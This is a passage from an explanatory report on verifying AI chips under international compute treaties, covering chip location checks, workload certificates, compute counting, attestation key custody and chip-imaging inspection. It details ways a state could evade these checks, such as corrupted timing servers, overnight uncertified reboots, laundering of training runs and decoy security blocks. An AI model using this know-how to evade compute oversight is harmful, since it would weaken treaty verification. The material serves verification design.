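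A treaty verifier usually has to establish that chips are at a declared site, which is harder than showing that they are outside a given country. In fibre, an error of 1 microsecond in the signing time shifts the distance limit by 100 metres. To distinguish two buildings a kilometre apart, the verifier would need to know the signing time to within about 10 microseconds and have a server very close to the site. A less precise check might show that a chip is in the right city, but its owner could still move it to a hidden data hall elsewhere in the city.

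The servers also need to be in the prover's territory if the data centre is far from the border. If a data centre lies 1,500 kilometres from the border, a server outside the country cannot receive a reply in less than 15 milliseconds, so it cannot limit the chip's possible distance to less than 1,500 kilometres. Servers inside the country give a better measurement but are within reach of the state they are meant to check. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. A corrupt server could also report a falsely short delay, making a distant chip appear nearby.

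The parties would therefore need servers that neither could secretly alter. Each might run some at agreed sites, under seals that both could inspect, and accept a location only when servers under different control gave compatible results. NVIDIA's servers would not meet that condition for a Chinese verifier, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about possible tracking. CSIS notes that even the trusted network needed for export enforcement under the Chip Security Act does not yet exist.

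### Silent and unregistered chips

A location check produces evidence only when a chip responds, and a chip may not respond even if its owner is following the rules. A cloud company seldom runs all its chips at once. Some chips are spares or await repair, and some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timing checks reveal little about chips in shipping or storage, because they are switched off. It suggests using timing checks first, then a video call or a visit if something looks wrong, and warns that an owner could stage a video or generate one with AI.

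A missing response is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than an outright refusal to cooperate. The treaty could make missing responses more informative by setting a rule in advance, for example that every registered chip must respond once a month or be available for inspection. For sites without an internet connection, inspectors could bring a server and run the exchange on site.

Sampling would keep the number of visits manageable. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 registered chips have not answered, and that the owner has secretly moved 300 of them. If inspectors choose 30 silent chips at random and ask to see them, their chance of picking at least one missing chip is

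1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent.

If the owner has diverted only 30 chips, the chance of detection falls to about 26 per cent, so the diversion could go undetected for several rounds. Inspectors would also have to make each chip sign a nonce in front of them, because an owner can move a serial-number label to another device.

IAPS describes a central register that would list the chips that ought to answer, with each chip's unique identifier, buyer and place of deployment. An owner who wanted to fake a location would then need chips registered close to where they really were, since a long delay would stand out. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on the list and update it whenever someone sold, moved or scrapped a chip. NVIDIA could supply the identities of its GPUs from its manufacturing records, but the other side would have to believe that the records were complete.

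The initial list would be the hardest part to get right. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, and the chips' present owners have no reason to declare them. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Those chips would not appear in any register that NVIDIA compiled. To find such chips, a verifier would have to compare factory output with the register and look for undeclared data centres using inspections, power-use data and intelligence.

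## From verified firmware to a record of what the chip computed

A GPU that answers every challenge from its declared building could be forecasting the weather, serving a chatbot or training a model that the agreement prohibits. Telling these apart requires usage attestation. The table lists four claims about usage that a treaty might require, each harder to prove than the one above it.

| Claim | What existing attestation offers | What is missing |
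|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware is running | Signed measurements from the GPU, the CPU and the TPM | Proof that the firmware stayed in place after start-up |
| A named program ran | A hash of the virtual machine's image, useful if the image is fixed and can run nothing else | The data the program used and how long it ran |
| The chips did a stated amount of computation | Nothing; GPUs have counters, but attestation reports leave them out | A signed count that the owner cannot alter |
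| Nothing else ran | Nothing | Complete records from every chip |

The claims that matter depend on the treaty's wording. Verifying a ban on certain training data requires evidence about one program and its inputs. Verifying a cap on the size of training runs also requires evidence that nothing else ran, because an owner could report a small run accurately and leave out a large one.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the usual attestation report covers only the protected environment's initial code and configuration, so it can identify a program only in a limited sense. Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are trying to cover what is loaded later. In EQTY Lab's method, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the starting software together with a temporary session key. The session key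 then signs any code or data that the machine loads for training. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that the job used the files its owner says it used. But the owner can start the same machine with ordinary software that keeps no such record, and the signed logs would not reveal it.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues outline a scheme meant to support all four claims. It relies on secure boot to ensure that AI chips and their host CPUs run only approved firmware and operating systems. This software then supervises every job and issues a workload certificate for it.

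1. The prover declares the job. It states whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. It doesn't have to declare the code separately, because the system software can read the code that the prover loads onto the CPUs.

2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the contents of memory.

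3. The system software tests whether the model, data and code comply with the agreement, for instance by running a safety evaluation.

4. The chip signs a certificate that links the result to the code, model and data behind it.

The checks could run directly on the cluster or inside a confidential computing environment. The system software could also sign a log for the verifier to examine later.

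Checking the declaration is the difficult step. The system software cannot treat whatever enters the cluster as training data and whatever leaves it as the trained model, because a prover could hide a forbidden model inside a harmless-looking output or generate training data within the cluster. The software would have to look for patterns typical of training, such as chips repeatedly combining their updates to the same set of weights. According to Baker and colleagues, who list this as an open research problem, nobody yet has a reliable way to find the real model and data when the prover is trying to disguise them, even with trustworthy system software.

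One possible deception is a "training" program that does no training. It reads finished weights concealed in its training data and copies them over the old ones, so the certificate describes a training history that never happened. A verifier could make this harder by accepting only programs with the structure of gradient descent, the standard training method:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ).

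Here Wᵢ stands for the weights at step i, Xᵢ for the batch of data, f for the model, and L for the measure of its error. The gradient gᵢ shows how the error changes with each weight, and u is the rule that turns gradients into an update. Baker and colleagues suggest that u should be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code, and that the verifier should recompute the gradient with its own program. A cheater would then have to hide any manipulation in f or L, which leaves reviewers much less to search.

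The certificates also depend on which machines take part in a job. A prover could connect a few chips that lack the approved software and use them for unrecorded work, or use a noncompliant CPU to send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require a certificate from other chips before working with them, or that the main CPU list every chip in the cluster in the job's certificate.

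### Software that stays in place

An ordinary attestation shows what a machine loaded when it started. Suppose a prover starts its chips with the approved software on Monday morning and answers the verifier's challenge. That night it restarts them with software that issues no certificates, then restores the approved version before the next challenge. Every attestation report is genuine, but the verifier has no certificates for the work done overnight. For workload certificates to cover everything the chips compute, the approved software must be present all the time.

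Baker and colleagues collect several ways to establish this. Current hardware often has an option to turn secure boot off. A firmware update could remove that option, although vendors that tried this in the past left exploitable flaws. A future chip could have a counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware and can never be turned back. The verifier could also send challenges at unpredictable times and demand fast replies, but this would not work for a data centre that is kept off the internet for security.

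Another method relies on working memory losing its contents when the power goes off. At start-up, the verifier sends an encrypted password, which the system software keeps only in that memory. If the chip can return the password a month later, it has not restarted. This seems feasible with existing hardware. However, honest operators also restart machines after faults, so the treaty would need a procedure for lost passwords.

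### Complete as well as authentic

A signature proves that a certificate is authentic, but a prover can still delete the certificate for a forbidden job and submit the rest. The verifier therefore needs to know how many certificates there should be, and Baker and colleagues describe four ways to find out.

- The chip keeps a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, in storage that can only increase, such as fuses. The verifier asks for a signed copy of the count with a fresh nonce.
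- The chip stays powered and keeps the certificates in its working memory until the verifier collects them.
- Each certificate states how much computation its job used, and the verifier compares the sum with the total for all the chips.
- The chip limits its own functions unless the verifier regularly confirms that it has received the latest certificates. This is a form of offline licensing.

A count would expose deleted certificates, but it would miss a job that the system software did not detect. Comparing the certificates with an independent total of the GPUs' computation could expose both, because the certified work would fall short of the total. The comparison has to cover everything the GPUs run, and data-centre GPUs also run physics simulations and other programs unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other chips, or letting the verifier rerun random parts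 of it.

### What performance counters measure

Engineers use a GPU's performance counters to find out why a program is slow, but NVIDIA turns them off in full confidential-computing mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that on a B200 in this mode, NVIDIA's profiling tool started but disabled its GPU tracing. The standard function for timing GPU work sometimes returned negative durations, so the benchmarks had to use a different clock.

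Readable counters would still be weak evidence. Debugging tools are designed for users who want accurate results, so software can typically choose which events to count, pause the counting and reset the total. A prover who controls that software could do the same between two inspections, or change the number before it is signed, so that the signature authenticates a false figure. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want the meter inside a secure part of the chip, with its own signing key. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

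Even an accurate count of operations needs interpretation. GPUs can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a treaty would have to define what it counts. Training programs also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, which exclude this repetition, from hardware operations, which include it. If a program recalculates all of these results, the hardware performs roughly a third more operations than the model needs. A prover that falsely claimed to do this could use the extra operations for a hidden job, and the total count would still match its claim.

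So a prover may want to exaggerate how much computation its declared jobs used. Baker and colleagues mention that it could also declare the same job twice, add calculations to the code that the chip never performs, or declare inference whose answers it can predict with less computation than running the model would take. The verifier could search for duplicates and ask the prover to reproduce intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider the added calculations the hardest of these to catch.

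Measurements from outside the chip could help check the counters, but they are imprecise. A power meter measures the energy a chip uses, but the verifier must estimate how many operations the chip performed per unit of energy, which varies with the program, temperature and clock speed. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may run at anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical speed. Statistical classifiers can use power and network patterns to guess what kind of work a cluster is doing. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training across ten model designs in cooperative conditions, but nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work.

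### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose an owner trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The total is

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If 1,000 of the run's 10,000 chips go unreported, the reported total falls to about 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The unreported chips could also train a separate model, and at the same speed they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days.

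A verifier who knew only the total and the number of chips might not notice. 10,000 chips running at 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would produce the same lower figure, and an honest owner's slightly inefficient program might run at that speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume efficient programs and offer technical help to owners who fall short. Signed counts from individual chips would distinguish the two cases more directly, because the verifier would see either 1,000 missing reports or 10,000 slightly low ones. Chips outside the register would not appear in either case.

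Workload certificates would give the verifier a second estimate to compare with the counts. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, that it processes. A certified run with 400 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the chips' counts added up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, the declared job would account for nearly all the computation they did. This is about as close as a verifier could come to proving that nothing else ran on them, and it works only if the counts are sound, every chip reports, and the owner has not exaggerated how much computation the declared job took.

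### Adding up reports without counting twice

A verifier can calculate a data centre's total work in one month by adding up the chips' counts, because each operation takes place on one chip. A limit on the computation used to produce a particular model is harder to check. Chips pass partial results back and forth, and if each result carries a running total, the same work can be counted more than once.

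In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends its result, labeled with that count, to a second accelerator. The second performs 1,000 more and sends back a result labeled 3,000. If the first accelerator adds this 3,000 to the 2,000 already on its counter, it counts its own 2,000 operations twice and reports 5,000 when the true total is 3,000.

Their solution is to keep a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed. When a device receives data, it compares the attached log with its own and keeps the higher count for each contributor. The total is then

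N = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ,

where nⱼ is the highest count received for accelerator j. In the example, the log has one entry of 2,000 and another of 1,000, however often the two devices exchange data. A log of a million contributors would take up about 30 megabytes, little enough to send with the data. A full record of every step would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that for 100,000 accelerators it would grow by about a gigabyte per second, so the cluster would have to check it in pieces.

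In this design, a guarantee processor on each accelerator's data path maintains the log. Existing GPUs have no such processor, so approved network software would have to maintain the log instead. Each accelerator also has to power down before the run so that no earlier results remain in its memory.

The log can still miss work done before the run began. An owner who reaches the limit could save the partly trained model, start a "new" run with a count of zero, and load the old model as if it were outside data. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering. They propose that an auditor certify where outside data came from, or that the system accept such data only after a delay. They estimate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting.

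Splitting a run across several clusters creates a similar problem. Each cluster can train a copy of the model on different data if the copies regularly share their averaged gradients. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry those averages between supposedly separate clusters. The owner could then combine two runs that were each within the limit into one run above it, without having to tamper with most of the chips. Better methods for training over slow connections will make this easier.

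### Prototypes of attested workloads

Developers have built working systems that support the claim that a named program ran. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most detailed recent example for training. Liu and Sharma want to let researchers prove what data went into a published model, so that readers don't have to repeat an expensive training run. Their software runs beside the training program and produces a signed chain of records, one for each training step.

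Each record contains a hash of the data batch and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after the step. It also depends on the previous record, so removing a step would break the chain. The software repeats a step at random intervals and compares the result with the record. In a simplified case where it repeats each step with probability p, the chance that k false steps all go undetected is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is less than 1 per cent for 500 false steps but 99 per cent for a single one.

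The fingerprints make it harder to cheat between steps. The software multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns and hashes the product θQ. Liu and Sharma prove that an owner who swaps in different weights without changing this product must alter many weights at once, a change that repeated steps are more likely to reveal.

The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs spread over several machines. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The 400-billion-parameter model in the calculation above is about 200 times larger than the largest model tested, so the overhead at that scale is uncertain. A verifier can use the finished record to check whether a given text was in the training data. If the data are open to inspection, the verifier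 can also check that the trainer did not use a text it claims to have withheld.

The system's weak point for a treaty is that it protects its signatures without a hardware root of trust. The signing code sits in a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but a state could assign a whole laboratory to unscrambling the program. Running the program inside a confidential virtual machine might replace this assumption with the somewhat safer ones that hardware attestation relies on.

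*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) similarly combines hardware protection with repeated calculations, for GPUs without confidential computing. It deals with differentially private training, which adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person's data. A protected area on the CPU holds the model, generates the noise and keeps the evidence, while an ordinary GPU calculates the gradients. The CPU recalculates a random sample of the GPU's work to catch false results. A verifier could divide the work the same way for older chips, although a CPU could recheck only a small part of a large training run.

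Newer GPUs can run the whole job in protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured how much this slows the work on one server. Training on eight B200s was 10 to 13 per cent slower, almost entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged. The models had about 41 and 43 billion parameters, much closer to commercial size. Inference slowed by only about 1 to 3 per cent with careful settings, but by 30 to 40 per cent with some standard software. The authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not test how secure the protected mode is. Their figures cover the protected mode alone, without any added records or checks.

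Baker and colleagues cite an evaluation pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They also mention a limited 2023 open-source tool for workload certificates. All these systems attest only individual jobs, so an owner with 10,000 GPUs could run an attested job on eight of them and leave no record of what the others computed.

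### Checking a workload without reading it

Usage reports could expose a developer's training code, choice of data and model weights, which may be worth billions of dollars. A rival government might learn something even from the dates on which large runs begin. Baker and colleagues reply that the checks can use confidential computing. The prover supplies its model and data in encrypted form, the verifier supplies its tests, and a program that both sides have read compares them and releases only a pass or fail result.

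The small output is an important part of the protection. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, so even a thousand answers could not leak a model of several hundred gigabytes. But if the verifier could choose the questions freely, the answers could still reveal whether the developer had used a particular technique. The prover would therefore want to limit the number of tests and what each could do, for example by allowing tests to query the model but not read its weights. The verifier may want to keep the test questions secret so that the prover cannot train a model just to pass them.

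This arrangement assumes that the isolation holds against both the prover and the verifier. The prover owns the machine and would benefit from reading the tests or forging a pass. The verifier's country may have designed the chip, in which case the prover must trust that the design has no hidden way to read its model. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that attackers could break current implementations of confidential computing.

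It also assumes that both sides can review the checking program and that the program can judge the prover's private code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) proposes using an AI model for part of that judgement. A publicly known model would read the private code during attestation and report whether it raised any concerns on an agreed list, without showing the code to anyone. The paper calls the result a "soft guarantee". A model can miss a violation, and a state that knew which model would be used could rewrite its code until it passed.

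If the parties don't trust confidential computing enough to run the checks immediately, the prover could keep detailed logs on its own premises and give the verifier only their hashes. Petrie and Aarne suggest opening such logs after an incident, as investigators do with a flight recorder, or after a delay long enough for the secrets to lose much of their value. The hashes would show whether anyone had edited the logs, but they could not recover logs the prover had destroyed, so the treaty would have to count a missing log as a refusal to cooperate.

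## Who holds the keys and who must be trusted

A verifier who accepts a signed report is trusting every organisation that could make a false report look genuine. A prover doesn't need to break any hardware to fake a report if one of these organisations helps the prover or has to obey the prover's government. The table lists the organisations roughly in the order they handle a chip.

| Party | What it could falsify | What it could withhold |
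|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The chip's functions, by hiding a second way to load firmware or understating its speed | Design files and known flaws |
| Foundry | The match between the design and the finished chip | The number of chips it made |
| Installer and certifier of device keys | A certificate for a key that is in no chip, or in several devices | Certificates for genuine chips |
| Firmware signer | Approval of firmware that misreports the chip's activity | Security updates |
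| Publisher of reference values | The list of good firmware | Hashes of sound firmware, so that honest chips fail |
| Operator of the attestation service | A pass or a fail | A result, or news that a key is no longer valid |

The certifier has the most direct power. If it certifies a key held in an ordinary computer, whoever runs that computer can sign valid reports about a GPU that does not exist. A dishonest firmware signer has a harder task, because malicious firmware has a different hash, which a verifier with an independent list of reference values would notice. To avoid detection, the signer would need the list's publisher to cooperate, or code that runs early enough to falsify the measurement. The service operator is the easiest to do without, since a verifier can compare the measurements on its own computer.

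NVIDIA fills every role except the foundry's for its own GPUs. Under terms it last revised in September 2026, NVIDIA issues the certificates, tells verifiers which are still valid, publishes the known-good firmware values and runs the attestation service. It could therefore pass off bad firmware as good without outside help. The terms also require a paid licence for commercial use. Customers can run NVIDIA's Trust Outpost software to keep local copies of the reference values and revocation data. A treaty body could use local copies to keep verifying chips during an outage, but the copies would go out of date if NVIDIA stopped cooperating.

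### An American chip in China

Suppose a Chinese data centre uses NVIDIA GPUs and the United States checks their reports. The US government can question NVIDIA's engineers, and the company is subject to US law. The government would still have to consider whether someone had stolen NVIDIA's signing keys or altered the chips at the foundry in Taiwan, and whether the Chinese owner had interfered with the hardware. But it could reasonably trust most of the parties in the table.

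China would have more to worry about, even though it is the party under inspection. It would need assurance that the chips had no hidden means of spying or shutting down, and that the United States could not fabricate a violation. NVIDIA could, on orders from the US government, revoke certificates or stop publishing the reference values for a firmware version, and chips that had not been tampered with would start to fail verification. China could protect itself to some extent by archiving each report with that day's reference values and revocation data. It could then show other governments that the chips had once passed.

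If the United States produced a report showing forbidden firmware on an NVIDIA GPU in China, China could reply that NVIDIA had certified a false key, and an outsider could not easily tell who was right. A jointly agreed list of the installed chips' public keys would help, because the parties could ignore any report signed with a key not on the list. However, NVIDIA burns the private keys into the chips during manufacture, so China would also have to trust that the company kept no copies.

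When a system requests attestation, NVIDIA's terms allow the company to collect the system's internet address and certificates that uniquely identify its GPUs. A Chinese operator would therefore give an American company a partial inventory of its chips just by using the service.

### The Chinese regulator's questions

The Chinese government has already raised such doubts in public. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU intended for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, and demanded an explanation and supporting material.

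The regulator's reasons, quoted by TRT World (2025), were that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was already mature. The regulator also pointed to the proposed Chip Security Act, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. An NVIDIA spokesperson, quoted in Tang's (2025) *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*, said that the company "does not have 'backdoors' in our chips" that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

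Neither statement settles the technical question. The regulator cited what Americans had said or proposed, which is weak evidence about the H20 itself. NVIDIA's denial depends on the company's word and concerns remote access. It could be true even though NVIDIA can sign firmware, because an owner normally has to install an update before it takes effect. That safeguard would give little reassurance to a state that must install updates to comply with a treaty.

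The suspicion also extended to NVIDIA's optional location software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reports that when the company developed the software in late 2025, the Chinese regulator asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, and the company again denied that they could. The article adds that security specialists thought location checks were possible without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. When Washington offered to permit exports of NVIDIA's H200, analysts nevertheless doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

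The dispute concerned American export controls, and China had no part in designing the functions it objected to. China might respond differently to a reciprocal system it had helped design. Negotiators still cannot assume China would accept NVIDIA's assurances.

### A Chinese chip checked by the United States

Suppose the same data centre replaces its NVIDIA GPUs with Huawei accelerators. Huawei designs the chip, certifies its keys, signs its firmware and publishes its reference values. From the American point of view, the prover's government can direct the company that holds all of these roles, so even a perfect attestation report would provide little more assurance than a signed letter from that government.

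| | NVIDIA GPU in China | Huawei accelerator in China |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the design, certificates, firmware signing and reference values | A US company | A Chinese company |
| What the United States must check for itself | Whether anyone has stolen keys or altered chips | Nearly everything behind the report |
| What China must check for itself | Whether the chip has hidden functions, and whether the United States could fake a violation | Mainly what the inspection itself would reveal |

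A reciprocal treaty would also cover American chips in American data centres. China would be the verifier there and would carry the same burden that the United States carries with Huawei's chips, so choosing a different supplier moves the problem from one government to the other.

Hardware security researchers often assume an honest designer and a dishonest factory. Baker and colleagues consider the case where the designer is also untrusted. The verifier then has to obtain the design, confirm that the chip matches it, test the design for flaws and hidden functions, and repair or stop using whatever fails. It has to do this for the hardware, firmware and operating system.

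An untrusted designer could also lie about a chip's performance. If a chip were twice as fast as its specification, a verifier who multiplied the official speed by the hours of use would miss half the computation. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with familiar ones, which gives an approximate estimate of their speed. The verifier could get a precise figure by working out the operations per clock cycle from images of the circuit and measuring the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

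### What Caliptra's openness leaves unproven

Caliptra would remove part of this burden. If a Chinese company built it into an accelerator, American reviewers would already have the design of that block. They would still need evidence that the factory built the published design, that the block controls the chip, and that its keys are secret.

Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. An accelerator could contain a flawless Caliptra block that reports approved firmware, while a second, undocumented controller starts the computing units with something else. A microscope image of the Caliptra block would still match the published design exactly. In Caliptra's simpler mode, a second controller isn't even necessary, because the rest of the chip supplies the measurements and can send false ones.

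In the version 2 subsystem, Caliptra authorises the chip's other firmware. This makes a decoy harder to build, but only if the chip has no other route for loading firmware. To check for one, reviewers would have to trace the reset signals, fuse connections and firmware paths from the Caliptra block into the manufacturer's own circuits, which the manufacturer may not want to disclose. They could also try to load unapproved firmware and see whether the chip refuses it. That test would catch a carelessly built decoy, but not a circuit that opens a hidden route only after receiving a secret signal.

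Published code also cannot show how the factory handled the keys. During production, each chip sends a request to the manufacturer's certificate authority, which approves the chip's identity. CHIPS Alliance describes an attacker who intercepts this request and substitutes their own key, so that the authority certifies an impostor. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests, but the specification does not cover factory security. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to consider whether their equipment could leak a chip's secret or write the same secret into several chips.

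The subsystem lets the chip generate the secret seed internally, receive it from the factory, or combine its own random data with a value from the factory. The combination seems best for two states that distrust each other, because the seed would be unpredictable even if one source were compromised. Someone would still have to ensure that nobody read the seed as it was written into the fuses.

### Matching the silicon to the design

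Confirming what a factory built usually means destroying some of its chips. Technicians remove the layers one at a time and photograph them with a scanning electron microscope. The verifier compares the images with the layout (the drawing the factory worked from), then checks that the layout implements the circuit the designer described. Baker and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry already uses these methods in failure investigations and patent disputes.

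Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a public test from 2023 on four chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They contained more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so a colleague changed the design files, and the team looked for mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing where the changes were. It found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which used the newest process.

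The search also produced 500 false alarms, about one for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a block the size of Caliptra's full subsystem would produce roughly 500, few enough to check by hand. But a whole accelerator is hundreds of times larger than Caliptra, and most of the false alarms, like the misses, came from the smallest process.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images to test whether better microscopes were needed. They averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove the noise, then compared the types. Their method found every planted change, with fewer false alarms than the earlier analysis on three of the chips but more on the 65-nanometre one.

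They also found that every chip's cell library included cells that do different jobs but look the same, or almost the same, in the images. At 28 nanometres, five pairs matched exactly by their measure. The 2023 test did not deliberately use such pairs, so its detection rates are a poor guide to what a knowledgeable attacker could hide. Dorschel and colleagues defeated the access controls of Ibex, the open-source processor in OpenTitan, by swapping only a few cells in a design that they did not manufacture.

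A designer can avoid the problem by leaving out the lookalike cells. An attacker's swap would then stand out, because no cell in the design would resemble the replacement. Excluding the five pairs from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013 per cent, its delay by 0.047 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. Any security block meant for a treaty should probably exclude such cells, but this can't help chips that already exist.

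These results also assume an honest designer and an attacker who only swaps standard cells. A foundry that cooperated fully with the attacker could make other changes that ordinary images do not reveal. The tests only go down to 28 nanometres, while NVIDIA's H100 is made on a process several generations finer. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. The evidence for imaging is therefore good for small security chips made on older processes, but much weaker for the root of trust inside a modern accelerator.

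### The price of inspection

Because imaging destroys chips, the verifier can examine only a random sample. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the chips and inspectors recognise every altered chip they image, they must image 299 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. At about $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the destroyed chips alone would cost about $9 million. If the images revealed only half of the altered chips, inspectors would need to image about 600. A change in the masks that the factory uses to print every chip would be easier to find, since one successful image could reveal it.

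Inspection also takes time because modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose speeding up the work by removing layers from many copies at once, so that each copy exposes a different layer, but this requires more microscopes and destroys more chips. Inspectors could save effort by imaging only the security block and the memory that holds its first boot code. That memory is worth examining because malicious boot code can leave itself out of the measurements. But imaging less of the chip makes it easier to hide a decoy's differences in the parts left unexamined.

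Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made. They could compare the masks with the agreed design, pick the samples themselves and observe the installation of keys, which cannot be reconstructed from later images of the chip. Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with cheaper controls, such as authenticated transfer of design files, restricted access and a log of every change. Full oversight would mean admitting a rival's inspectors to some of the most closely guarded factories in the world. Each side could avoid this by using a foundry it trusts, as the US Defense Department does through its Trusted Foundry Program, but the other side would have no reason to trust that foundry.

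Disclosing the design also has a commercial cost. Baker and colleagues think it may be lower than it looks, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs and customers may value a product that outsiders have checked. This will not reassure a company whose newest design has not leaked. A confidential review that released only its conclusions would reveal less, but the reviewers would need a computer that both sides already trusted, which is what they are trying to establish.

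### Sharing control of firmware and keys

A chip that matches its design will still run bad firmware if the wrong person can approve it. The prover and verifier could start by producing the reference values together. Baker and colleagues suggest emulating an approved start-up inside a confidential computing environment and recording the resulting hashes. This would let the prover keep its code private without requiring the verifier to accept the designer's list. The two parties would have to repeat the process for each new firmware version, on a machine that neither could manipulate.

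Requiring several signatures would go further, and Caliptra already checks two on its own firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the owner. If the chip maker provides the necessary fuses and the owner's key is registered in them, Caliptra rejects firmware that doesn't have both signatures. The owner's key also affects the chip's certificate, so a remote verifier can check which key the chip accepts.

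For an American accelerator with Caliptra in a Chinese data centre, this would protect China, because the manufacturer could not replace Caliptra's firmware without the owner's approval. With a Chinese accelerator, both signatures would come from the prover's side, so the United States would gain no protection. In that case, the treaty could replace the owner's key with one that the two governments control jointly. In a threshold signature scheme, for example, each government holds a share of the private key and neither can sign alone.

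Joint control gives each government a veto, including over urgent security fixes. A neutral third party could hold a third share, so that any two of the three could sign, but each government would have to trust it not to side with its rival. Existing NVIDIA GPUs could support such a scheme only in part, because the boot code that performs the first signature check is in read-only memory.

Licensing raises the same issue more sharply, since whoever can refuse a licence can stop a chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover approve its own licences on a small number of designated chips, while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would learn of every licence without being able to refuse one. The prover might keep spare approval chips in a secure place in case somebody sabotaged the first set.

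### Withdrawing a key

Some keys will eventually leak, and the parties must be able to cancel them without disabling every legitimate chip. Caliptra handles this fairly well for firmware. Its fuses identify several acceptable manufacturer keys, so the owner can block a compromised one and switch to the next. A counter in the fuses can also stop the chip from returning to older, vulnerable firmware. Manufacturers may turn this counter off, but the chip's certificate reflects the setting.

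Caliptra also keeps a cumulative record of its own firmware updates since the last full restart. Suppose a chip starts with version A, updates to a faulty version B while running, and then to a repaired version C. A report on the current firmware alone would show no problem, even though B might have interfered with other data. The record would show that B had run, and the verifier could demand a restart or an inspection.

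Cancelling a chip's identity is more disruptive. Caliptra has no general service for revoking owner identities, so CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of the identities they accept or to revoke a certificate higher in the chain. If the manufacturer's certifying key leaked, revoking its certificate would invalidate every chip that depended on it. Inspectors might then have to visit each site and re-register the genuine chips. If the hardware itself were flawed, the parties might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

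The treaty also has to settle who may revoke keys. A government that could revoke them alone could make its rival's compliant chips fail verification, but if both governments had to agree, a state that had stolen a key could block its revocation. One compromise would let either side suspend a key immediately, but the affected chips would be physically inspected rather than counted as a violation. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, as long as inspectors could handle the extra visits.

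### When both sides inspect the same device

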